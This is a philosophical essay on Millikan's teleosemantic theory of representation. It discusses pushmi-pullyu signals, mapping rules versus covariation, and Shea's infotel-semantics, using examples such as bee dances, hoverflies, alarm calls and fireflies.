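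Some representations are both directive and descriptive. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks to it. If selection favoured the call only for this effect, its directive content is *come here now and eat*. Coming feeds the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content *there is food here now*. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee's dance in the worked example is also a pushmi-pullyu representation, with the directive content *fly 1,500 metres on a bearing of 190 degrees*.

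Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief and a desire joined together. A belief that there is food nearby leads to eating only when it combines with a desire to eat, which requires a capacity for practical inference. A chick needs no such capacity if the call leads directly to running. The bee is a less straightforward case, because there is evidence that a dance first leads a watching bee to mark a position on an inner map, and bees ignore a dance that indicates nectar where they have previously found a large body of water. Millikan replies that if the bee uses the mark only to fly to that position, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation.

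She suggests that human intentions also have both kinds of content. Someone who intends to visit the dentist on Tuesday uses the intention to direct action, and also treats the visit as a fact about Tuesday when making other plans. The two contents are the same in this case, unlike those of the hen's call.

Artiga argues that this account makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. The argument can be put in three steps:

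1. Every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect in response to it.
2. If a representation is supposed to make its consumer produce an effect, it has that effect as directive content.
3. Every representation therefore has directive content.

This would leave no purely descriptive beliefs for Millikan to contrast with the hen's call. She could reply that a belief is not supposed to produce any one effect. The belief about the umbrella leads me to look in the closet if I want to stay dry, and has different effects if I am trying to work out whether Susan returned it. But the system that draws inferences from the belief also has a function, so Millikan would have to explain why its effects are not directive contents too.

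### Why isomorphism is not enough

Millikan describes the relation between a set of representations and their contents as an isomorphism, or more loosely a homomorphism. In its simplest form, an isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing of two sets that preserves structure. Let *f* turn any dance by 10 degrees, and let *g* turn any direction by 10 degrees. A pairing *I* of dances with directions preserves this structure if, for every dance *x*:

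*I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*))

Turning the dance and then applying the rule gives the same direction as applying the rule and then turning the direction.

In several places Millikan treats this correspondence as the basic relation of representing, and brings in functions only to explain how representations can be false. Peter Godfrey-Smith and others have objected that isomorphism is far too common to do this work. Shea illustrates the problem with an invented code, in which the number of waggles corresponds to distance:

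| Waggles | Distance under *I* | Distance under *I** |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under *I*, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, while *I** follows no such formula. These are two of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair five dances one-to-one with five distances.

Requiring the pairing to preserve structure does not exclude *I**. Let *f* add one waggle to any dance of one to four waggles, and let *g* take 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150, and 150 to 100. Under *I**, adding a waggle corresponds exactly to applying *g*. Each of the 120 pairings has a suitable *g*, defined as *g*(*y*) = *I*(*f*(*I*⁻¹(*y*))). If isomorphism alone determined content, a dance of three waggles would represent nectar at 100 metres, at 60 metres and at every other distance in the table.

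Shea answers on Millikan's behalf that the Normal explanation determines the pairing. Suppose bees have responded to three waggles by flying 100 metres, and this has fed the colony when there was nectar at 100 metres. If the same holds for the other rows, *I* gives the contents. If the bees had instead flown the distances under *I**, and found nectar there often enough, *I** would have given the contents. Millikan accepts this consequence and allows mapping rules to be as bizarre as one likes.

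On Shea's reading, the objection fails because isomorphism does not determine content. But accepting this reading also means giving up Millikan's claim that isomorphism is the basic relation, since isomorphism now results from the contents that functions assign. This matters for reading 4 as well. Requiring a set of states to correspond to the world *by some rule* excludes almost nothing, because some rule always exists. The requirement has substance only when the consumer's past successes determine the rule.

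The simplicity of *I* can still matter for new cases. If a single mechanism in the bees divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, then a first-ever dance of six waggles represents that there is nectar 50 metres away. *I** is only a list of five pairs, so it assigns no content to that dance.

### How a mapping rule differs from covariation

The position of Polaris in the night sky corresponds to geographic north whether or not anyone uses it. Behavioural ecologists call such a thing a cue when an animal exploits it, and reserve "signal" for something a producer makes for a consumer's use. Mann and Pain argue that cues and signals relate to the world differently. What a signal is supposed to correspond to depends on how its producer and consumer came to fit each other, while natural processes other than this co-design determine what a cue corresponds to.

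The beaver's splash covaries with danger, but also with the fright of the beaver that makes it and with ripples on the pond. Diving at the splash helped beavers survive because it got them away from danger. The fright and the ripples don't explain that benefit, so the mapping rule mentions only danger. The rule is based only on the cases where diving helped, whereas a measure of covariation would also have to count every false alarm. This is why Millikan can argue that a state need not covary well with its content.

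The rule also allows a signal to be correct by accident. Suppose a beaver slips, and its tail hits the water just as a wolf reaches the bank. The wolf did not cause the splash, but the splash is still true because there is danger at that place and time. If the other beavers dive and escape, they succeed, but not in the Normal way.

### Whether the theory yields real content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that teleosemantics fails to account for content, because adding a function to covariation does not produce it. They accept that organisms have inner states whose function is to track conditions in the world, and that these states explain successful behaviour. In a car with automatic headlights, a process tracks the light level and turns the lights on when it gets dark. This process can fail, but Hutto and Myin deny that this gives it content about the world that could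 be false. On their view, basic minds have no content, and content appears only with social practices.

Mann and Pain agree that covariation does not constitute content. They accept that Dretske's and Neander's theories can fairly be read as adding functions to correlations, but argue that Millikan's theory uses functions to define a different relation, mapping. A frog's visual signal maps onto the world as it is supposed to when the frog snaps at a fly, but not when it snaps at a shadow, and this difference explains why only the first snap gets food. Mann and Pain conclude that the signal can be true or false, and that critics who want something more have mostly not said what it is.

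John Haugeland imagines a species of bird that eats butterflies. Some of the butterflies are poisonous, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have evolved a yellow-detector that stops them from attacking. A pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the detector, although butterflies with those stripes are generally edible. Haugeland holds that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because responding to them is part of how the detector normally works. He thinks genuine representation requires a commitment to how objects must behave. Mann and Pain reply that he has not ruled out that such a commitment could itself rest on proper functions.

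Millikan's theory also suggests a more direct answer, that the detector's signal represents poisonous prey. Holding back from an attack has benefited these birds because the butterfly was poisonous, not because of its colour. Every bird of the species is therefore wrong each time it rejects a striped butterfly, even though its detector works exactly as the other birds' detectors do.

Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about much of what happens in the frog, including the role of proper functions. Mann and Pain therefore suspect that the dispute over whether to call the signal true or false is only about words. But Hutto and Myin also require that a state with content represent its object in a particular way, or under a particular description. The usual motivation for this requirement is a puzzle that goes back to Gottlob Frege. Someone can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt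 that the evening star is, although both are Venus.

Mann and Pain deny that teleosemantics has to meet this demand. They argue that Millikan's 2017 account of such puzzles, which doesn't appeal to ways of representing, is consistent with her theory of content. If that account works, a frog's signal can have a truth condition without presenting the prey under any description. If it fails, Millikan will need something more to explain human beliefs about Venus, but showing that the frog's signal needs it too would take a further argument.

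## Millikan's arguments that content does not require covariation

If a signal gets its content from a rule that explains its consumer's past successes, it might represent a condition that it seldom or never accompanies. Four arguments for this conclusion appear in Millikan's work or in other philosophers' accounts of it, but one shows only that a signal can be unreliable, and another is mostly about causes.

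### Signals that are usually wrong

The first argument starts from the fact that most sperm never reach an ovum:

1. An item can have a function that items of its kind seldom perform. Reaching an ovum is a function of sperm, although very few do it, because only the ancestral sperm that did it passed on their tails.
2. A descriptive signal represents the condition that explains its consumer's past successes.
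3. That condition may have held on only a small minority of the occasions when the signal occurred.
4. A signal can therefore represent a condition that is usually absent when the signal occurs.

Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) makes the comparison with sperm while discussing male hoverflies, which hover in one spot and dart after passing females. Speed matters more to them than accuracy, so they also chase pebbles, distant birds and midges almost too small for a person to see. A male's behavior can be described by the rule of darting after anything that takes up about half a degree of his field of view, or by the rule of catching any female he sees. He follows the first rule far more reliably, but Millikan holds that only the second is one of his biological purposes, because his ancestors reproduced only when they caught females.

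Her point concerns purposes, but it extends to content. Suppose an inner signal sets off each chase. Chases benefited ancestral males only when the target was a female, so on Millikan's theory the signal represents that a female is passing. The signal is false every time the male chases a pebble.

Success can be rare, however, even when true representations are common. A hoverfly can chase a real female and lose her in the wind. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, describes someone tied to a railway track who has only true beliefs about the approaching train and still can't escape it. She also describes someone who wrongly expects rain, takes an umbrella, and stays dry when a water pipe bursts. The figures for sperm concern success, so the argument also needs cases like the pebbles, in which the represented condition is absent.

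The signal can still covary with females even in those cases. Suppose that it occurs 200 times in a week, twice for a female, and that no female passes without setting it off. P(female | signal) is 2/200, or 0.01, and P(female | no signal) is zero, so the signal covaries with females although it is wrong 99 per cent of the time. The argument therefore defeats theories that require reliability, such as one on which P(C | R) must be 1, but by itself it defeats none of the four readings.

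The argument can refute reading 1 (present covariation) with the added premise that functions depend on history. If females vanish from a meadow, the males' signal no longer covaries with them, like the dog unit on the island without dogs, but the signal keeps its function and therefore its content. The argument does not refute reading 2 (past covariation), because the signals of ancestral males did covary with females.

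The comparison with sperm shows that an item can have a function it seldom performs, but not that a signal could acquire a function without ever covarying with its content. Sperm swim whether or not there is an ovum ahead, and selection did not favour them for swimming only when there is one. A descriptive signal, however, has to help its consumer do better than if it ignored the signal, and it is hard to see how a signal unrelated to its content could do that.

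### An alarm that has never been right

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, presents Millikan's view with an example that has no successes at all. The argument runs:

1. Engineers design an instrument to detect radiation leaks. It sometimes sounds, but there is never a leak.
2. Every alarm is therefore false.
3. A noise that represented nothing could not be false, so each alarm represents that there is a leak.
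4. P(leak | alarm) and P(leak | silence) are both zero, so the alarm has never covaried with leaks.
5. A state can therefore represent a condition with which it has never covaried.

Bechtel agrees with Millikan about this. If covariation depends on what has actually happened, the example is a counterexample to readings 1 and 2, but not to reading 3 (the function of covarying), since the engineers built the instrument to sound when there is a leak and stay silent otherwise. The example is also compatible with reading 4 (correspondence of the system), because one rule pairs the alarm with a leak and silence with safety.

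A defender of reading 1 might reply, as with the dog unit, that the alarm would sound if there were a leak. But the instrument could have been defective from the start, like the smoke alarm that was wired backwards. Millikan points out that a can opener built on a new principle is still a can opener if it doesn't work. She quotes Christopher Robin's remark about the brake he made for a train: "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She says the joke is that he calls it very good, not that he calls it a brake. Similarly, an instrument that could never have detected radiation would be a bad leak alarm, but its false alarms would still be about leaks.

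The more serious difficulty is that the alarm gets its function from people who can already think about radiation. Millikan's theory allows things to get functions from people's intentions. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood, and the screwdriver inherits the function of doing exactly that from the person's intention. But a theory of how content arises in the first place would be circular if it relied on such functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A defender of covariation can therefore accept that the alarm represents leaks and require covariation only of states whose content does not come from anyone's thoughts.

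A similar case may occur in nature, without a designer. If a rat falls ill within a few hours of eating something, it later avoids everything with that taste. Millikan imagines a rat that eats soap and then falls ill from an unrelated infection. In her view, the rat now has the biological purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if soap is harmless and no other rat has ever been ill after eating it. Suppose an inner signal then makes the rat spit soap out. On her theory, the signal plausibly represents that the food is poisonous, although the taste of soap has never covaried with poison.

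The rat's learning mechanism does have the right kind of history, though. It helped ancestral rats because the foods they ate before falling ill had often caused the illness. The new signal has no record of covariation, but it comes from a mechanism that spread because tastes and poisons were related. The example therefore defeats reading 2 for the individual signal, but it does not show that content could arise where nothing had ever covaried with anything.

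Bechtel still calls measuring covariation a primary tool for discovering what serves as a representation. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues used it in their 1959 study of the frog's retina to find cells that fired faster when small blob-like shapes moved across their receptive fields. Bechtel says that calling these cells *bug detectors*, rather than *small-moving-blob detectors*, also requires considering that the frog's response is suited to catching bugs. A researcher with only the records of the radiation alarm would face a harder task. If all the false alarms came from voltage surges, the records would look like those of a surge detector, and the researcher would have to find out what the staff do when the alarm sounds.

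### Signals that no one has produced before

New signals provide an argument that requires neither a designer nor a malfunction:

1. Selection favoured the honeybee's dance because dances matched the location of nectar according to a rule.
2. The rule assigns a location to every dance it covers, including dances that no bee has performed.
3. A bee performs one of these dances for the first time, and there is no nectar at the location it maps to.
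4. The dance is false, so it has a content.
5. Dances of exactly this type have never occurred together with that content.
6. A signal can therefore have a content with which it has never covaried.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, calls such a signal "bee dance no. 879" and explains why it is a problem for simple versions of teleosemantics. Those versions base a signal's content on past uses of that very signal, and a dance performed for the first time has none. The usual solution is that selection favoured the mapping rule as a whole, as with Shea's dance at 84 degrees. Artiga adds that a dance bees had performed only a few times would raise the same problem.

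It is not obvious that the rule should cover cases missing from the record, because a rule with an exception for dance no. 879 would fit all the past successes equally well. Millikan discusses this problem as part of a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein, about what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". The sums the person has done so far fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives different answers for numbers the person has never added.

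Her answer relies on how the hoverfly intercepts a mate. To intercept a female, the male must turn through an angle equal to the position of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular speed, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, the calculation gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he must turn 130 degrees in the opposite direction. Millikan says the male has the purpose of making this turn whether or not any hoverfly has been in exactly that position before.

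Suppose that no ancestral male ever met a female whose image moved in one direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A rule with an exception, under which males do nothing at those speeds, would fit every past success. But the exception played no part in those successes, so an explanation of them can leave it out, just as an explanation of why a red coat with a fur lining keeps you warm can leave out its color. Millikan acknowledges that this answer assumes an objective difference between a simple rule and one with an artificial exception. Someone who rejects that assumption could also deny that the rule for dances covers the new dance.

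If the answer works, new signals are counterexamples to readings 1 and 2 as claims about each individual signal, but not to reading 4, because the argument relies on a rule for the whole set. That set may also still have to have covaried in the past with what it represents. Suppose bees have danced at 80, 82, 86 and 88 degrees, and there was usually nectar in the corresponding directions. The angle of the dance then covaries with the direction of nectar, even though no bee has danced at 84 degrees.

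Shea describes an intermediate case in which 84 degrees and 300 metres each appear in the history of selection, but never in the same dance. When he discusses how a code could acquire its contents, he assumes that the number of waggles correlated with the distance of nectar "often enough to be worth acting on".

### Contents that do not cause their signs

Another argument concerns the direction of causation:

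1. If a representation's content had to cause it, nothing could represent a future event, a direction that has no effect on the evidence for it, or an action that no one has yet carried out.
2. People have true beliefs about tomorrow's weather. Navigators find north from Polaris, the North Star, although the direction of north has no effect on the star. A motor command has its content before the arm moves.
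3. A representation's content therefore need not cause it.

For beliefs about facts, this is a much stronger objection to requiring causation than to requiring covariation. A barometer's fall covaries with the storm that follows, and so can a belief based on it. If it rains the next day seven times out of ten when someone expects rain, and one time in ten when they don't, the belief covaries with rain that has not yet fallen. A navigator can use the position of Polaris to find north because the two stay aligned. These examples count against Neander's theory and a general version of Piccinini's causal condition, but they don't refute any of the four readings.

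Some philosophers think that Millikan gives causation too small a role. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on her work, describe an objection by Peter Godfrey-Smith. If a state responds to X but is useful only because X and Y have a common cause, then on Millikan's theory it represents Y, however remote Y is from anything its producer can track. In an example from Paul Pietroski, a creature responds to the light of dawn, and on Millikan's theory its response means that there are no predators in that direction. Millikan replies that beliefs about the future also share a cause with what they represent, and nobody finds their contents strange. She thinks Pietroski's example seems odd partly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to one of its subsystems. Either way, the light must coincide with safety often enough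 for the response to be useful, so this example also involves covariation.

Directives are a better case for the argument. Most motor commands do covary with the movements that follow them, but an individual directive need not covary even with later events. The desire to square the circle is a counterexample to both reading 1 and reading 2, because nobody has ever squared the circle or ever will. Ryder and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a state of the motor cortex can direct the limbs into an arrangement that neither the animal nor its ancestors have ever adopted. If the attempt fails, that directive has never succeeded.

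An individual directive may have no history of success, but the system that produces it does, as with the bee's dance. Selection favoured motor systems because their commands often brought about the movements they specified. If the limbs had always moved just as they would have without the commands, the commands could not have acquired the function of moving them.

### Covarying as a function

None of the four arguments rules out Reading 3, but Kingsbury objects to it more directly. The historical account treats functions as effects, and covarying with rain is not an effect of a belief about rain. The belief's effects come through what it leads someone to do, such as taking an umbrella. Ryder and colleagues attribute a similar view to Millikan. On this view, true representations usually carry information about the world, but whether they do depends on where they came from rather than on what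 they are for, which is what determines their function.

A defender of reading 3 can reply by assigning the function to the producer. Producing a signal when danger is near is something a producer does, so selection can favour it for that. Neander's theory takes this form. Millikan responds by considering beliefs that are true by accident. Suppose I infer from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. My belief carries no information about where he is, but it serves me as well as a well-founded one would. Millikan concludes that selection favoured belief-producing systems for producing true beliefs, not for producing them in a particular way.

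This argument is convincing about the consumer, which can use a true belief whatever its source. It is less clearly right about the producer, since Neander could reply that luck does not produce true beliefs often enough to explain why a system for forming them spread.

Even if the function belongs to the producer, being supposed to produce a signal when its content holds is not quite the same as being supposed to make the signal covary with that content. The producer can do what it is supposed to do on a single occasion, but covariation depends on a comparison across many. Suppose a night watchman calls out "all's well" at random times in a town where all is always well. He is right every time, but his call doesn't covary with whether all is well, because P(all is well | call) and P(all is well | silence) are both 1. The hoverfly's signal, by contrast, covaries with females and is nearly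 always wrong.

### How much covariation selection needs

Millikan's theory requires some past success, because functions depend on it. She writes that the conditions on which a function depends must have held often enough for a "critical proportion" of ancestors to perform it, or for them to perform it a critical proportion of the time. Artiga likewise says that these conditions must hold "usually enough" for a trait to evolve. How often is enough depends on how much a success helps the animal and how much a failure harms it, as with the toad's snapping. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, Millikan's examples of representations that are not natural signs include very cautious warning signals, which animals give when there is no danger.

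The white-browed scrubwren, for example, gives a trill call when a predator approaches, and other scrubwrens flee. The following model uses made-up figures to illustrate when it pays to respond to such a call. Suppose that fleeing gains a bird 20 units if a predator is present and costs it 1 unit if not, while staying put counts as zero. If the probability of a predator is *p*, the average gain from fleeing is:

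20*p* − (1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 1

Fleeing is worthwhile when this is above zero, or when *p* is greater than 1/21 (about 0.048). If the probability is 0.10 after a call and 0.01 otherwise, a bird that flees after a call gains 1.1 units on average, while one that flees without a call loses 0.79. The call is therefore worth heeding even though it is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

Alarm calls can also miss many predators. Suppose birds call on 100 of 1,000 occasions, and 10 predators appear after a call while 9 appear on the other 900 occasions. Nearly half of the predators then arrive without warning.

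The next table shows the total gain from three ways of behaving over 1,000 occasions, 100 of which include a call. In the last two columns, the call is unrelated to predators.

| | Predators on 10% of occasions with a call and 1% of others | Predators on 10% of occasions, with or without a call | Predators on 1% of occasions, with or without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flee only after a call | 110 | 110 | −79 |
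| Always flee | −601 | 1,100 | −790 |

Fleeing only after a call beats never fleeing if P(predator | call) is greater than 1/21, and it beats always fleeing if P(predator | no call) is less than 1/21. It is therefore the best of the three policies only if a predator is more likely after a call than without one. But a call can covary with predators without making this policy the best. If the probabilities were 0.10 after a call and 0.06 otherwise, always fleeing would be better.

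In this model, selection favours heeding the call over both alternatives only if the call covaried with predators in the past. The call need not have been reliable, and it need not covary with predators now. If the predators die out, the birds will lose a unit each time they heed the call, but on Millikan's theory it will go on representing danger until it loses its function.

The result depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose predators are present on 10 per cent of occasions whether or not there is a call, and no scrubwren tends to flee all the time. Birds that flee after a call gain 110 units, while birds that never flee gain nothing, so the response spreads even though the calls are random. Every time fleeing helped a bird, a predator was nearby. A theory that bases content only on past successes therefore seems to imply that the call represents predators, although it has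 never covaried with them. It would be more natural to say that the call just makes the birds flee now and then, which happens to be good for them. To reach that conclusion, the theory would need a further condition, and past covariation is an obvious candidate.

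## Whether the user of a representation needs information

A theory that bases content on past success may also have to require that a signal once covaried with what it represents. Nicholas Shea proposed a requirement of this kind in *Consumers need information* (2007). His argument, which doesn't involve random alarm calls, is that without this requirement Millikan's theory cannot explain how true representations help animals succeed. Godfrey-Smith had briefly raised the same worry in 1996.

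### The circularity objection

John wants a beer, believes that there is one in the fridge, goes to the fridge and gets it. The truth of his belief seems to be part of the reason why he got what he wanted. Godfrey-Smith calls truth a "fuel for success", and he points out that it can play this role only if being true and succeeding are different things. Millikan's theory seems to tie them together, because it identifies the content of a representation with the condition that accounts for its consumer's past successes. Artiga sets out the resulting argument as follows:

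1. Teleosemantics explains what it is to have a true belief by appeal to the success of the behaviour that such beliefs cause.
2. If success explains true belief, then true belief cannot explain success.
3. If teleosemantics is correct, therefore, true belief cannot explain success.
4. True belief does help to explain success.
5. Teleosemantics is therefore false.

Shea compares the problem to a joke in Molière's *Le malade imaginaire*. A candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. Similarly, we might explain that some bees found nectar because the dance they followed was true. On Millikan's theory, the dance was true because the condition held under which flights like theirs have succeeded. So the explanation seems to be that the bees succeeded because conditions were right for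 success.

Shea does not think such an answer is completely empty. It rules out that the bees found the nectar by luck, or because another animal led them to it. But he considers it only "thinly" explanatory, since it places this flight in a familiar pattern without explaining why true dances lead to food.

Definitions of other mental states can run into the same trouble. If pain is just whatever state makes people pull away from things, we can't explain why someone pulled her hand away by saying that she was in pain. One remedy is to define pain by several causes and effects, such as bodily damage and anxiety as well as withdrawal. An observer could then tell from her injury and anxiety that she was in pain, without seeing her pull her hand away, so the pain could explain why she did. Shea applies this remedy to content by adding a condition on a representation's input to Millikan's condition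 on its effects.

A defender of teleosemantics could instead reject step 4 and accept that content does not explain success, an idea that goes back at least to Hartry Field in 1978. Artiga advises against this because a theory of content would hardly be worth so much work if content explained nothing, and because we routinely explain people's successes by their true beliefs.

### Infotel-semantics

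Shea's extra condition uses a notion that he calls correlational information. A state R carries the correlational information that C obtains if and only if, for a common natural reason within some domain of space and time:

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

The inequality defines covariation, and the words before it restrict where and why it has to hold. The domain matters because the same sign may correlate with different things in different places. For example, the alarm calls of one bird species correlate strongly with cats in towns but better with sparrowhawks in the country. Shea also requires a natural reason for the correlation, such as a causal connection, because he thinks accidental correlations explain nothing.

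Stegmann notes in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* that Shea's chances are objective and "not merely a matter of frequencies", so a record of past cases is only evidence of those chances. Stegmann also notes that R can coincide with C most of the time without carrying correlational information about it, as the night watchman's call coincides with all being well.

Shea calls the theory that results from adding this condition infotel-semantics. A representation of type R has the content C if:

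- (a) Rs pass between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of representations, and every representation in the range meets the other three conditions;
- (b) Rs carry the correlational information that C obtains;
- (c) an evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions the fact that Rs carried information about C; and
- (d) C is the condition, specific to Rs, that accounts for the evolutionary success of the consumer's behaviour in response to them.

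The producer, the consumer and the success condition all come from Millikan. Conditions (b) and (c) require covariation. Condition (b) is reading 1 (present covariation) limited to a domain. Condition (c) is stricter than reading 2 (past covariation) because the past covariation must also help explain why the system survived. Neither condition requires much reliability, so the hoverflies' signal can satisfy both even if it is wrong 99 per cent of the time, but the scrubwrens' random calls satisfy neither.

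Shea states the four conditions with "if" rather than "if and only if", and he considers only representation in simple organisms. So his definition doesn't strictly imply that a state without correlational information lacks content. But he added the information condition because he thought true representations could not otherwise explain success, and both Millikan and Artiga read him as requiring such information for simple representations.

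Condition (b) allows a fuller explanation of the bees' success. Given the dance, nectar was more likely to be 1,500 metres away on a bearing of 190 degrees, and the bees responded by flying there. We can establish that the dance raised this probability without mentioning whether any flight succeeded, just as a chemist can establish that opium contains morphine without observing its effect on anyone.

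### Millikan's reply and locally recurrent information

In her 2007 reply to Shea, Millikan argues that we can explain a behaviour's success by the truth of the representation behind it without mentioning natural information, the kind that smoke carries about fire. She accepts that simple representational systems depend on natural information, but she uses it only to explain their inputs, and she thinks Shea has chosen the wrong kind of natural information even for that.

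Her later book *Beyond Concepts* (2017) indicates how she thinks explanations by truth work. Bar-On, in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of notes that Millikan lightly edited, quotes her as saying that explanations by belief and desire refer to "a kind of engineering principle". Selection has produced mechanisms that guide action using inner items whose structure maps onto affairs in the environment. In the case of the bees, the followers found the nectar because the dance set the direction and length of their flight according to a rule, and the nectar was where the rule placed it. This explanation does not depend on how the dancer came to dance correctly. If a confused bee had hit on the right dance by luck, her followers would have found the nectar for the same reason.

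A lucky dance isn't a counterexample to infotel-semantics, however. Condition (b) is about types of signal, and Shea seems to hold that an individual signal carries whatever information its type carries. On that view, the lucky dance carries information about nectar like any other dance of its type. The example supports only the conclusion that this flight succeeded because there was nectar at the end of it, whether or not dances in general raise the chance of finding nectar.

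In Millikan's view, simple systems use "locally recurrent" information, a notion she developed in her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*. In an example from Shea's review of the book, a certain facial appearance correlates with your mother's presence, and because faces change slowly, the correlation will still hold in a year. The domain of a natural sign includes the places and times in which the reason for its correlation continues to hold. Millikan can therefore use the domain to decide which cases to count when measuring a correlation. Counting the cases on which the consumer is inclined to act would have required her to know what the consumer would do in circumstances that never arise. Her definition also allows signs of a single individual, such as your mother, which Dretske's notion of information excludes because it relies on laws of nature.

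Two independent states of affairs can be correlated because they persist side by side. In the northern hemisphere, the direction of magnetic north and the location of oxygen-poor water are correlated in this way, and magnetic bacteria exploit the correlation.

For Shea, any increase in the chance of what is signified is enough, provided there is a natural reason for it. Millikan requires a correlation "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use", through selection or learning. As Stegmann notes, this requirement is in the past tense, so a correlation that no animal has ever used would not count, however strong it was. Information of this kind therefore depends on its user's history as well as on the sign and what it signifies.

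If Stegmann is right, locally recurrent information couldn't replace correlational information in Shea's answer to the circularity objection. Shea needs an ingredient he can specify without mentioning success, but a correlation counts as locally recurrent information only if using it has already made a difference to selection or learning. This is no problem for Millikan, who doesn't use locally recurrent information to explain why true representations succeed. In his review, Shea describes a different role for such information, saying that organisms need it for Millikan's kind of representation to evolve.

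Stegmann reports that Millikan later moved away from the notion, partly because it was difficult to decide which cases to count. By 2013 she was describing natural information as an affordance, roughly an opportunity the environment offers to a particular kind of animal.

### Whether past success breaks the circle

Artiga agrees with Millikan that the theory needs no condition about information. His first argument is that content depends on what has already happened, whereas a dormitive virtue depends on what a drug would do now. If R is defined as the state that caused successes 1 to *n*, it can still explain success *n* + 1. Biologists similarly distinguish an adaptation, which past selection produced, from a trait that is adaptive in the present environment. Elephants' tusks are probably adaptations, but they are no longer adaptive because hunters kill elephants for ivory. Calling a trait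 an adaptation doesn't imply that it is useful now, so when it is useful, its being an adaptation can help explain why.

Shea had anticipated this argument, and replied that appealing to past successes doesn't make the explanation more substantial. I think he is partly right. Suppose the medical candidate had said that opium put this patient to sleep because it is a kind of thing that has put patients to sleep before. That explanation isn't circular, but it is hardly better than citing a "dormitive virtue".

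Artiga holds that a signal's content at any time depends on what happened before that time, so truth can explain earlier successes in the same way as present ones. But this explanation doesn't cover the first animals to benefit from responding to a signal. There were no earlier successes to give the signal content, so its truth couldn't explain theirs. They may have benefited because some condition was more likely when the signal occurred. If so, covariation explains their success, although there was not yet any content for it to be part of.

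Artiga's second argument is that teleosemantics already sets several conditions on content. A signal must pass between a producer and a consumer, both must have functions, and they must have evolved to cooperate. When we credit a signal with content, we imply all of this as well as a record of success. This resembles the remedy for the definition of pain that Shea himself endorses. But these conditions mostly concern whether a signal has content at all, and do less to explain how its truth leads to success.

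In my view, the most convincing part of the defence is that the objection confuses having content with being true. Past successes give a dance the content that there is nectar 1,500 metres away on a bearing of 190 degrees. Whether the dance is true depends on whether there is nectar there now, not on any past or present success. Step 1 is therefore correct about content but not about truth. The nectar helps explain why the bees were fed, just as the beer in the fridge helps explain why John got one.

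Even if the direction of the flight and the location of the nectar already account for the bees finding food, content adds that the bees respond to the dance as they do because such responses have matched the location of nectar in the past. When the dance is new, calling it true also implies that a mechanism that was right often enough before has been right again, in a case no bee had met before. Content therefore explains considerably more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

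### How much information can explain

Artiga then argues that even if the objection were sound, infotel-semantics would not escape it, because almost everything carries information in Shea's sense. Shea also calls such information "absolutely ubiquitous" in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*. The low calls of fin whales, for example, correlate with the presence of a male, the breeding season, seasonal migration and an absence of concentrated sea ice nearby. Condition (d) excludes most of these from the content of the call. But Shea added condition (b) to supply the explanation that (d) could not, and Artiga doubts that such a weak condition can supply it.

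He gives the example of fireflies. Females of the genus *Photinus* attract males by flashing at a certain frequency. *Photuris versicolor* imitates the flash and eats the males that come. The following table gives invented numbers for 1,000 occasions on which a *Photinus* male might see a flash.

| | Flash (100 occasions) | No flash (900 occasions) |
|---|---|---|
| *Photinus* female nearby | 60 | 90 |
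| *Photuris* predator nearby | 40 | 45 |

The probability that a female is nearby is 0.60 when there is a flash and 0.10 when there isn't, so the male's brain state in response to the flash carries the information that a female is nearby. The same state also carries the information that a predator is nearby, because the probability of that is 0.40 with a flash and 0.05 without one. Artiga argues that since the state carries information about predators as well as females, carrying information can't by itself explain why the male succeeds.

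The male's brain state also carries the same information whether it is true or false. States of that type raise the probability that a female is present, so this one carries that information even on the night he flies into a predator. A reviewer of Artiga's paper suggested that Shea could restrict information to true signals. But then only true signals would meet condition (b), and if content requires (b), no signal could be false, which was also the problem with the crude causal theory.

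These arguments show that information doesn't explain why one approach to a flash succeeds and another fails. The presence of a female explains that. But information can still explain why males with a habit of approaching flashes do better than males without it, because flashes covary with females. In the table, a male has a 60 per cent chance of meeting a female if he approaches a flash, compared with 10 per cent if he sets out without a flash to approach. Shea's objection concerned the explanation of individual successes, but his extra condition mostly helps to explain why the habit is beneficial.

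Artiga's other complaint is that infotel-semantics denies content to a dance that no bee has performed before if there is no nectar at the location it maps to. He reasons that such a dance has never occurred together with its content, so it can't meet condition (b) or (c). His verdict on (b) is questionable, since Shea's chances are not frequencies. Whatever makes other dances raise the chance of nectar might make this one do so too, even though this dancer is mistaken. But Artiga is right about (c), because a new dance can't help explain why the system survived.

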